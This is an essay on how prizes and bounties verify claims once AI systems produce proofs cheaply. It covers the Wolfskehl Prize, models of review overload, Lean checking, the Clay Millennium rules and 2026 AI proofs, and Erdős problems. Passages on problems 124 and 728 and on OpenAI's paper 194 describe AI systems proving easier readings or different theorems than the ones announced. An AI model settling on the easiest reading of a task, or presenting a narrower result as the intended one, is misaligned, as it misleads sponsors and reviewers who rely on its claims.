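# Designing bounties and prizes that hold up when AI systems submit the claims

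## How prizes and bounties decide which claims to pay

A prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance for a stated result, such as the proof of a theorem or a working machine, and usually pays once. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid report of a certain kind. Software companies, for example, run bug bounties that pay outsiders for each security flaw they find. In both cases the sponsor sets the rules, judges the claims and pays. A claim is what a submitter says they have achieved, together with the evidence they offer for it.

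Most research funding pays for effort. A grant agency picks a person and a plan, and it pays whether or not the plan works. According to the Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, a government offering a prize can set a goal without deciding who is best placed to reach it or which technical approach is most promising, and it pays only if somebody succeeds. Challenge Works (2026) adds that the freedom to choose a method attracts unconventional entrants, who sometimes find things the usual candidates would not.

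Paying for results shifts the risk of failure from the sponsor to the entrants. It also changes when the sponsor judges and how much there is to judge. A grant committee does its hardest judging before it funds the work, on a limited number of proposals, while a prize sponsor does it after the work is done, on however many claims arrive. The verification cost is the expert time and money needed to decide whether one claim is sound, and the sponsor bears some of it for every claim, including the worthless ones.

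Scientific sponsors have traditionally used three filters to limit the cost of checking claims and avoid paying for mistakes. First, claimants must publish the whole argument in a fixed form, which exposes missing steps and lets others recognise a result that is already known. Sponsors then wait before paying, because referees may miss a subtle mistake in a few weeks that specialists find later when they try to use the result. An expert panel also rejects correct arguments that answer a different question from the one the sponsor asked, and decides who deserves the credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prizes still combine all three filters. Bug bounties work faster and rely mostly on triage, a first sorting of incoming reports into valid, invalid and duplicate.

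### The Wolfskehl Prize

These filters had to handle a heavy load of claims after the Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen announced a prize of 100,000 marks on 27 June 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The money came from the will of Paul Wolfskehl, who had trained as a physician but turned to mathematics when multiple sclerosis made a medical career doubtful.

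Earlier prizes for Fermat's Last Theorem had attracted few entries. Corry (2007), in *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem*, found that the Paris Academy received five memoirs in 1850 and eleven in 1853, and that a Belgian contest in 1883 received two. Wolfskehl's prize was much larger, worth more than £1 million in 1997 money.

The society seems to have expected trouble. In its announcement, which a French journal printed as *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908), it refused manuscripts written for the competition and said it would consider only work that had appeared in a periodical or was on sale in bookshops. It asked authors for at least five printed copies. It would pay no sooner than two years after publication, so that mathematicians in Germany and abroad could give their opinion of the proof. It also kept complete freedom to decide who won.

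Even with the publication rule, more than 620 people claimed a proof within a year, and the academy had received over 5,000 manuscripts by the time it paid the prize in 1997, according to a Times Higher Education report from that year. Corry separately counts more than a thousand false proofs printed between 1908 and 1912. The rule was weak because it required printing but not refereeing, so a pamphlet sold in a bookshop qualified. It spared the academy some reading but passed that work on to editors and reviewers elsewhere.

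One German journal, the *Archiv der Mathematik und Physik*, assigned three mathematicians to find the errors in the attempted proofs. Lipke (1912), in *Shorter Notices*, reviewed the 111 attempts they had discussed so far and found that none succeeded or contributed anything of value towards a solution. The claimants included engineers, artillery captains, apothecaries and cabinet ministers. Apart from simple algebra mistakes, Lipke could sort nearly all their errors into ten types. Some claimants proved a statement and then used its converse. Others argued in a circle, or left out a step that was as hard to prove as the theorem itself.

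The number theorist Edmund Landau, who arrived in Göttingen in 1909, handled the correspondence there. He had a reply printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and gave each manuscript to a student to fill them in. By the 1970s the academy's secretary was returning complete nonsense immediately and passing anything that looked like mathematics to a junior assistant in the mathematics department. Both methods depended on the claims being obviously wrong. A single error invalidates a proof, and a student can find the first one quickly if it is elementary and comes early, so each claim took little work to check, even though the number of claims was enormous for the time.

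The prize money clearly affected how many attempts arrived. Corry cites Walther Lietzmann, a Göttingen schoolteacher close to the mathematician David Hilbert, who observed that attempts became less frequent after inflation had wiped out most of the fund. Only DM7,500 remained after the currency reform of 1948. Attempts never stopped entirely, though. The Daily Telegraph's *The Wolfskehl Prize*, an account of the 1997 ceremony, reports that the academy still received one or two letters a week from people looking for the proof that Fermat might have had in mind.

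Andrew Wiles collected the prize that year. The sum had grown back to DM70,000 according to Times Higher Education, or about DM75,000 according to *27th June*, a page on the history of mathematics site MacTutor. Wiles had first announced a proof in 1993, but close reading then revealed a gap that took about a year to repair. A waiting period exists to catch this kind of error, which occurred in an expert's argument built on the best methods of the day and which no printed form would have found. The corrected proof appeared in 1995, and the two-year waiting period began then.

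In eighty-nine years the academy paid the full sum once, for a correct proof. The filters protected the money well but people's time much less, and the Telegraph's account describes the judges' visible relief that work which had interrupted their own research was over. The prize also had a benefit that Corry thinks historians have overlooked. Several first-rate mathematicians published on the theorem for the first time just after the announcement, and one of them, Philipp Furtwängler, wrote in 1910 that the interest the prize had aroused was the reason for publishing without further delay. The academy also paid Arthur Wieferich for a partial result, though the sources disagree on whether the amount was 100 marks (Corry) or 1,000 (Lipke).

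### When a claim costs little to make

Even a bad proof of Fermat's theorem took its author some evenings of work, and a plausible one took years of training. Economists call such effort a costly signal. If an action is easier for able people than for others, observers can infer something about ability from who takes it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that scientific filtering always depended on this. Writing a plausible paper used to require expertise, data and revision, so authorship itself was evidence of seriousness. Peer review developed around that effort, though nobody wrote it down as an assumption.

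The best measurement of such a signal disappearing comes from a labour market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Before language models came into wide use, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted who would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored applications fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. In the paper's simulation of the older market without this signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

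Unlike a cover letter, which is only evidence about the worker, a proof is the product itself, so a sponsor who reads it closely enough can find out whether it is right. But when AI systems write the proofs, the sponsor loses the guide to which claims deserve a close reading. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a similar loss within the text of a proof. Human authors tend to leave traces where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and these show a reader where to slow down. AI-written proofs can present the routine steps and the hard ones equally smoothly.

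*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) presents a mathematical model of peer review in which researchers know how good their own work is but the editor does not. The editor sees only each submission's scope, meaning how ambitious it is, and uses this to decide how deeply to review it. When ambitious work takes a lot of effort to produce, weaker researchers do not find it worthwhile to imitate. As production gets easier, the editor has to demand ever more scope to distinguish stronger researchers from weaker ones, and greater scope takes reviewers longer to check. Eventually the review time required exceeds any finite limit. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers make the problem worse by withdrawing, because an hour of their time now verifies less.

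That last step matters less for a prize, whose sponsor can pay its judges, than for a journal that relies on volunteers. A more important result of Achim's is that if the editor could observe quality directly, the same fall in production costs would never reduce verified knowledge and could increase it. In the model, abundance does harm only because the editor can't tell sound work from unsound work without checking it.

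Submissions are already rising. Achim cites publishers' figures that show submissions to Elsevier growing from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, while Springer Nature reported growth of over 30% in 2025. On one large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. If each researcher can produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available to check each manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). Bounty programs are affected too. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that at curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, the confirmed rate (the share of reports that turn out to be real vulnerabilities) fell to roughly 5%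 in 2025.

### What a panel's approval is worth

A falling share of sound claims does more than waste the judges' time. It also makes their approval less reliable, even if they read as carefully as before. The following figures are an illustration and describe no actual prize. Suppose a panel passes 95% of sound claims and 2% of flawed ones. If s is the share of entries that are sound, the share of accepted claims that are sound is

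0.95s / (0.95s + 0.02(1 − s)).

Now keep the number of sound claims at 150 and let only the flawed ones multiply.

| Sound share of entries | Total entries | Sound claims accepted | Flawed claims accepted | Sound share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,000 | 142.5 | 17 | 89% |
| 5% | 3,000 | 142.5 | 57 | 71% |
| 0.5% | 30,000 | 142.5 | 597 | 19% |

The panel is equally competent in every row, but in the last row four out of five claims it approves are wrong, so a sponsor who pays a single prize to the first claim that passes will probably pay for a mistake. To raise the share of correct claims among those it approves back to 89% by strictness alone, the panel would have to approve only about one in 1,750 flawed claims, instead of one in 50.

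Having a second panel reread only the claims the first accepted takes much less work. In the last row, a second panel with the same error rates would read about 740 claims instead of 30,000, and the share of accepted claims that are sound would rise from 19% to 92%. This assumes that the two panels make their mistakes independently. If both miss a flaw for the same reason, the second reading adds very little. A waiting period works on the same principle, since it opens the claim to readers whom the sponsor did not choose. Neither remedy reduces the work of the first reading, which still covers all 30,000 claims.

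Real checks can be far weaker than the panel in the example. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites an experiment in which 936 AI agents produced studies and founded their own journal. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also flagged 10 of 16 corrected versions. The sample is tiny, but if these rates held, accepting only the claims that referees didn't flag would raise the share of sound claims from 15% to about 17%, which hardly justifies the time spent reading them.

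Bichler and Gopal also model how a certificate loses credibility, which they define as the genuine share of what the certifier endorses (the table's last column). As that share drops, the endorsement is worth less to honest authors, so some of them stop submitting and the share drops further. In their model, the decline is sudden once the amount of junk passes a certain level. Cash reduces this effect for a prize, because 100,000 marks will buy the same things whoever else has won, but it does not help a sponsor whose award is valued mainly for its prestige.

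AI systems thus put three pressures on prizes and bounties: volume, flawed claims and checker exploits. A high volume of submissions uses up the judges' hours and pushes a programme down the table. Flawed claims look sound but are wrong, incomplete, already known or about a different statement, and a panel will pass more of them as they become more convincing. Checker exploits appear when a sponsor tries to escape the other two pressures by using a checker, a program that accepts or rejects claims automatically. A checker exploit is a submission that the checker accepts because of a fault in the program, whether or not the claim is sound.

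In mathematics the checker is usually Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which the author, human or machine, writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Asterisk's *Automating Math* likens checking the proof to clicking a "verify" button. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. This step takes almost no effort, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. But the kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one the sponsor intended. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that a person who knows both the mathematics and the formal language must always decide this.

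When the two theorems differ, the result is a statement mismatch, which is a valid formal proof of something other than what its author announced. This can happen even to careful people. Kallel and El Louadi's example is Flyspeck, a long project that used other proof assistants to verify the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack equal spheres. The intended theorem says that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, with a single constant c for all packings. The theorem the project proved lets c change from one packing to the next. The two statements differ in the order of two quantifiers, and the mechanical check does not reveal this.

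## The Millennium Prizes and the AI proofs of 2026

For the best-known prizes in mathematics, experts decide whether a proof answers the problem the sponsor set. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, named seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with help from the company's model Claude. Lean has checked every step of both proofs. The institute has not paid for either, and its rules require it to wait at least two years after a qualifying publication.

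### From publication to payment

The Clay Mathematics Institute's current *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* dates from September 2018. The institute does not accept direct submissions and ignores requests to recognise a solution. Instead, it follows what mathematicians are discussing, because it assumes that a plausible solution to such a famous problem would be "effectively unmissable".

A solution must appear in what the institute calls a Qualifying Outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. The journal must have a named editorial board, an editor who knows the field well enough to choose suitable referees, a published refereeing process that the institute trusts, and a place in MathSciNet, a standard database of mathematical publications. These conditions exclude a pamphlet sold in a bookshop, which counted under the Wolfskehl rules. The institute keeps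 no list of qualifying journals and won't tell an author whether a particular one qualifies. But it can relax or drop any of the conditions if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is probably correct.

At least two years must pass after publication. During that time the solution must survive rigorous examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide, so two years without any response to it would not be enough. As evidence of acceptance, the institute may look at the number and quality of papers and books about the solution by independent researchers, conferences on it, awards for it, and anything else that indicates a consensus.

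The institute examines the mathematics only after all this. It decides whether the solution merits detailed consideration and, if so, convenes a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. By then a journal's referees and much of the field have already read the proof, at no cost to the institute.

The solution must also be complete and answer the questions in the official description of the problem. A proof can pass a check in Lean and still fail this condition, as a case from 2026 shows. The Yang–Mills problem, from particle physics, asks for a certain kind of mathematically rigorous theory and a proof that it has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, a group that assessed a Lean submission on the problem found that it constructed a theory satisfying a standard set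 of axioms but left the mass gap open.

### The Poincaré award and the rules on credit

The institute has awarded one Millennium Prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that a closed three-dimensional space has the overall shape of a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman began posting a proof online in 2002 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years writing out the details. The prize came more than seven years after the first posting, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The institute announced the award on 18 March 2010, under an earlier version of the rules.

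The slow procedure had identified a correct proof, but Perelman turned the money down, as R&D World's *Russian Mathematician Rejects $1 Million Millennium Prize* (2010) reported that July. The online summary *Millennium Prize Problems* attributes his refusal to the institute's failure to also offer the award to Richard Hamilton, who had developed the technique on which the proof relied.

The 2018 rules give the institute wide discretion over credit. Rule 8b requires it to pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published. It may mention that earlier work in the prize citation or recommend that the people behind it share the award. Rule 8c allows it to make no award if it can't settle whether a solution is correct, who deserves the credit or whether an award is appropriate. It can reopen a negative decision if new information emerges,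 but only after another two years. Under rule 8d, any person may receive a prize except current members of the institute's boards and people with certain close ties to it, as US tax law defines them. The institute gives no reasons for its decisions and normally keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years.

### Navier–Stokes: a company as solver

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed within a finite time. The official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. According to A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). According to C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings.

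OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. OpenAI had set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems a week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write and check it in Lean.

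Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) cites an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars, which is more than the prize is worth. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the money. This has no formal effect, because the institute's procedure has no step for claiming a prize. The institute could still make an award, and OpenAI could decline it, as Perelman did.

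The outside force matters more for the mathematics than for the prize. A fluid that breaks down under a force might stay smooth when left alone, so a proof of C does not refute A. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof, also in machine-checkable form, that blow-up occurs with no outside force. Terence Tao described the result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Their theorem answers the question about the fluid itself, but OpenAI's theorem was already enough under the official description, which allows a force. The rules do not reserve the prize for whoever publishes first, so the institute could treat both teams as solvers and divide the money, or decide that one result was enough.

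Both teams built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had found a way to layer infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Their method fell short of the prize because it needed an outside force that was not smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

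Rule 8b closely fits the case of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Europa Press's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) led with the rule three days after OpenAI's announcement. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the prize going to the two of them, since the institute can't give it to an AI. That would stretch the rule's wording, which provides for including earlier authors in an award and so seems to assume that there is also a solver to share it with. But the institute alone interprets its rules, so it could read this one more broadly.

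Buckmaster's own complaint is harder for the rules to handle. He and Alpöge had worked on related problems for most of a year with several AI models, including OpenAI's. His statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from that unpublished work. OpenAI replied that neither had seen any of it before its release. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). OpenAI also recognised the pair's priority on a related result about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids.

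Rule 8b does not cover this dispute because it applies only to published insights, and ideas that a mathematician types into a company's chatbot are unpublished. The institute also has no power to inspect the company's records. If the award depended on resolving the dispute, the institute could use rule 8c to pay nobody. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the broader problem as whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. A sponsor who wants to credit the right people may need claimants to keep and disclose records of how they used AI, which the Clay rules do not require.

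The race also made the mathematics harder to read. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned a more elegant account of their work, but rushed out three papers after OpenAI heard of their progress. Buckmaster apologised for one of them, calling it "AI slop". The institute's two-year wait gives nobody a reason to publish a few hours earlier, but these teams were competing for priority, and the prize rules have little influence over that.

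OpenAI's paper raises a further question about eligibility. The European Mathematical Society notes in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the company is the paper's author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. The prize rules provide for payment to one person, or to several solvers or their heirs, but do not explain how to identify the solvers when the author is a company.

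The Clay Mathematics Institute committed itself to very little. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026), it wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described its own process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told Europa Press that these were exciting times for mathematics, with much to consider.

### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof without a paper

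The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, places a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes result. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain them. On 21 November, two organisations that support Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed the proof.

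TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge put the code on a personal website. The site has no editorial board or referees, so under the ordinary conditions the two-year waiting period has not started. The institute could start it by relaxing those conditions and accepting the code in place of an article. To do so, it needs expert advice that a published solution is likely to be correct, which is easy to give after a successful check in Lean.

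No referee or committee could read the code in the usual way. At one line per second for eight hours a day, 17 million lines would take about 590 days to read without pausing. Human judges can examine the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, which are short by comparison, and let the machine check the rest. A journal would also want a human-readable account. Alpöge intends to write one and expects other people to simplify the argument a great deal.

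This time there is at least a person to pay. The rules do not require a solver to work without AI or to have mastered every part of the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news summarises Alpöge's own account, in which the mathematician steered the search, starting from an easier problem and looking for a setting that would combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a key step near the end. The rules do not specify how much a person must contribute to count as the solver. The Israeli newspaper Globes (2026), in an article on whether the mathematician or the AI will get the prize, reports that the institute is struggling to decide, and quotes Bridson's comment to the BBC that the rules date from before the AI era. Bridson also discussed the future of the prizes with the mathematics podcast Numberphile on 2 December.

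Two days later the Clay Mathematics Institute published a fuller response, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and predicted an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that its rules came from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but held that their principles remain valid and that an unhurried evaluation is still valuable.

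### Whether a machine-checked proof needs two years

There is a good argument that the wait has become redundant. If Lean has checked every step, readers should have no wrong step left to find. People still have to rule out a fault in Lean and a mismatch between the formal statement and the original problem. Lean has had bugs, and readers found a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes formalisation. But specialists can look for such faults directly, by running the proof through a different checker or studying the formal statement. This takes weeks, and it is unclear what another hundred weeks of general reading would add.

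The institute wrote in December that its principles concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, takes a similar view in Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026). He accepts that the machine has verified the Riemann hypothesis but counts something as a theorem only if people can "understand it and explain it and put it in a lecture". In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that after OpenAI's announcement some mathematicians said they were not learning much from the Navier–Stokes solution.

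This is a coherent reason to wait, but it changes what the sponsor is paying for. Both problems now have proofs in the usual sense of the word. The 2018 rules require general acceptance and never mention understanding. Mathematicians used to accept a proof once enough of them had followed it, so acceptance implied understanding. Now a field could accept and use the Riemann hypothesis because Lean has checked the proof, years before anyone can explain why it is true. Papers, conferences and awards might then show a consensus based on the machine's check. To require understanding, the institute would have to ask more specifically for evidence that people can explain the argument. AI systems have also made papers easy to produce, so the number of papers about a solution is weaker evidence than it was in 2018.

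If understanding is the goal, the prize also rewards the wrong stage of the work. Rule 8b lets the institute include people whose insights came before the solution, but no similar rule covers those who explain it afterwards. The mathematicians who wrote out Perelman's argument in detail received no share of the prize, and for a proof of 17 million lines, explaining it may be the larger part of the human work. The institute could amend its rules or interpret "multiple solvers" to include people who explain a proof. Otherwise it will pay for finding proofs, which AI has made fast, while volunteers do the explaining that it says it values.

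The delay does little harm in the institute's case. Both proofs are public, so anyone can use them before any prize money is paid, and OpenAI does not want the money. The delay also allows time for evidence about credit to emerge. A two-year delay would be much harder on a small team that had borrowed to pay for computing.

### What happens when other sponsors copy the rules

Many claims will still arrive as ordinary text without a Lean proof, and for them a waiting period still serves to catch errors. How well it works depends on how many people read each claim. Suppose, for illustration, that with full attention readers find the error in a flawed claim at a constant rate of 1.5 a year, or after eight months on average. The share of flawed claims that survive t years is then e^(−1.5t), which is 5% after two years.

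If AI systems produce ten times as many plausible claims for the same readers, each claim receives a tenth of the attention. The rate then falls to 0.15 a year, and the share that survives two years rises to e^(−0.3), or 74%. The table also shows the effect on a pool in which 15% of claims were sound at the start, assuming readers never reject a sound one.

| Attention per claim | Flawed claims that survive two years | Sound share of surviving claims | Wait needed to catch 95% of flawed claims |
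|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5% | 78% | 2 years |
| Half | 22% | 44% | 4 years |
| One fifth | 55% | 24% | 10 years |
| One tenth | 74% | 19% | 20 years |

With a tenth of the attention, a two-year wait raises the share of claims that are sound only from 15% to 19%. A sponsor could restore the original protection by waiting twenty years, but few people would work for a prize with that long a delay.

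Even the first row is optimistic, because some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose that readers find half of the errors at a rate of 2.7 a year and the other, subtler half at 0.3. The average is still 1.5, but 28% of flawed claims survive two years, and nearly all of those contain subtle errors. AI-written proofs may have a larger share of subtle errors, since they present hard and routine steps equally smoothly.

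A Millennium problem largely escapes this dilution because readers concentrate on the few claims that look serious and matter most. Specialists want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and whether they can use the method elsewhere, and anyone who found a fatal error in a prominent proof would become well known for it. A hundred extra manuscripts on minor problems would draw little of their attention away. The risk for a famous problem is that readers overlook a correct proof. The institute assumed in 2018 that nobody could miss a plausible solution, but plausible solutions were rare then. If hundreds of convincing texts claimed to settle P versus NP, the Millennium problem about the limits of efficient computation, a correct one from an unknown author might go unread for a long time, though a Lean proof would help it stand out.

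The Göttingen academy had to answer thousands of letters about Fermat's Last Theorem. The Clay institute avoids this work by refusing direct submissions and sending hopeful solvers to journals, where editors and referees do the first sorting without pay from the prize fund. Journals can handle the extra work for seven problems, most of which they would want to publish on anyway. If hundreds of smaller prizes adopted the same rule, their sponsors would all be relying on referees who already turn down most invitations to review.

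The rest of the procedure would also work poorly for a minor prize. Suppose a sponsor offers $5,000 for a technical result that interests thirty people. If the sponsor copies only the two-year wait, nobody may read the proof closely in that time, and the sponsor could pay for a wrong proof. If the sponsor also requires general acceptance, a correct proof may never attract the papers and conferences that count as evidence, and nobody will be paid. The sponsor would do better to pay referees to check the proof, which experts would do for free for the Riemann hypothesis, or to write the formal statement itself and require a Lean proof of exactly that statement.

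## Open problems solved in bulk: the Erdős list and OpenAI's 722 papers

A claimed solution to a Millennium problem has thousands of potential readers, while most open problems interest a few dozen people. AI systems began solving these smaller problems in late 2025, and by October 2026 they were solving them by the hundred. Much of the early work was on questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996.

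Erdős posed well over a thousand problems and offered money for some of them, from about $25 to $10,000 depending on how hard they seemed. He judged the solutions himself. After he died in 1996, his friend the mathematician Ronald Graham kept paying the prizes. Winners could choose either a cheque from Graham or one signed by Erdős, which they could keep as a memento but not cash. Graham died in 2020, and no published rules specify who judges solutions now.

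Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a public database of the Erdős problems. It records each problem's wording, its source, any progress and any sum that Erdős offered, but it does not pay anyone. Each problem has a discussion page where people can post solutions. Readers check the argument, consult the paper where Erdős posed the problem, and search for earlier solutions. Many entries also link to a formal statement in Lean. Bloom marks a problem as solved once the case is convincing. "Open" on this site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution.

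There is no public record of anyone paying an Erdős prize for an AI solution. The strongest candidate is the unit-distance problem, for which Erdős offered $500. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number grows barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this on 20 May 2026. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ > 0.

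Prize money probably didn't affect OpenAI's decision to try the Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it tried the model on a collection of them to test whether advanced models can contribute to frontier research. Attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem became rarer when inflation destroyed the Wolfskehl fund, but a company that wants to test or advertise a model will produce solutions whatever the prize is worth. Sponsors therefore can't count on small prizes to keep the number of submissions down.

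### Old answers and easy readings

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, explains that the model had taken the answers from the internet and Weil deleted the post. The database had listed the problems as open because Bloom had not come across the papers that solved them. Finding those papers helped the database, but a sponsor would have had no reason to pay for the answers as new solutions.

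Original solutions soon followed. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reported in January 2026 that several problems had moved from open to solved within weeks, with AI credited in many of the solutions. Mathematicians who assessed these cases found that AI had made progress by itself in some and found relevant earlier work in others.

Loose wording caused a different difficulty. Problem 124 asks whether sums of distinct powers of several fixed whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, can produce every sufficiently large integer. In a 1996 paper with three co-authors, Erdős posed a version that leaves out the lowest powers, including the zeroth power, 1, and requires that the fixed numbers have no common factor. He later restated the problem without the common-factor condition, and it is unclear whether the restatement allows 1. In November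 2025 Harmonic's AI system Aristotle, working from a formal statement in Lean, proved the version that allows 1. The proof was correct but did not settle the 1996 version. It was short because allowing 1 makes the problem much easier.

Something similar happened in January 2026 with problem 728, which asks when certain products of factorials divide others. A first AI attempt met the written conditions trivially. Readers of the database worked out what Erdős had probably meant, and AI systems then solved that version too.

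Nobody cheated in either case. An AI system looking for any argument that satisfies the written statement will tend to settle on the easiest reading, which a human specialist might dismiss as not what Erdős wanted. If a large prize were at stake, the claimant could insist on the written wording, and the sponsor would have to pay for the easy version or argue about what it had intended.

### The release of 6 October

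Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI published a much larger batch of 722 papers, written by an internal model, that claimed progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. Some of the claimed solutions are partial. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

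A day later the company withdrew three papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. They make up under 1% of the papers without code, but the true error rate could be higher because nobody has systematically checked the rest. Claims from the same source can fail together, so a sponsor that paid per paper would have paid three times for one mistake.

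When most attempts fail, even a low error rate per attempt can make a large share of the published results wrong. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on fewer than one in ten. Suppose, for illustration, that the model writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the problems it cannot solve, and that no later check catches any of them. More than 70 of the 372 results would then be wrong.

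Sources disagree about how much of the release comes with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of the papers do, but he also gives a figure of 290 theorems, which would be 40% of 722. DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) puts the number of machine-verified papers at 162, or 22%. The simplest explanation, though a guess, is that 162 is the number of problems with a formal proof, not the number of papers. That would be 44% of the 372 problems, which roughly agrees with Buzzard's figures because several papers can deal with the same problem.

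Buzzard also found that in around 38 of the 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. This leaves about 252 papers, or 35% of the release, whose code could support the main result. For the other 470 or so, readers have to rely on the written argument. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet systematically run the basic tests that AI-generated Lean code needs, although there is no particular reason to expect failures.

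### Lech's conjecture

Buzzard's example is a conjecture in commutative algebra that Christer Lech posed in 1960. A local ring is an algebraic description of a shape near one point. Its multiplicity is a whole number that measures how irregular the shape is there, such as 1 at a smooth point and 2 where a curve crosses itself. Lech's conjecture says that if a local ring R maps to another local ring S in a well-behaved way, called a flat local map, then the multiplicity of R is at most that of S:

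e(R) ≤ e(S).

Paper 194 of the release claims to prove Lech's conjecture with no restriction on the dimension or the number systems involved. Lean accepts the accompanying code, but the main theorem in that code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not Lech's conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself.

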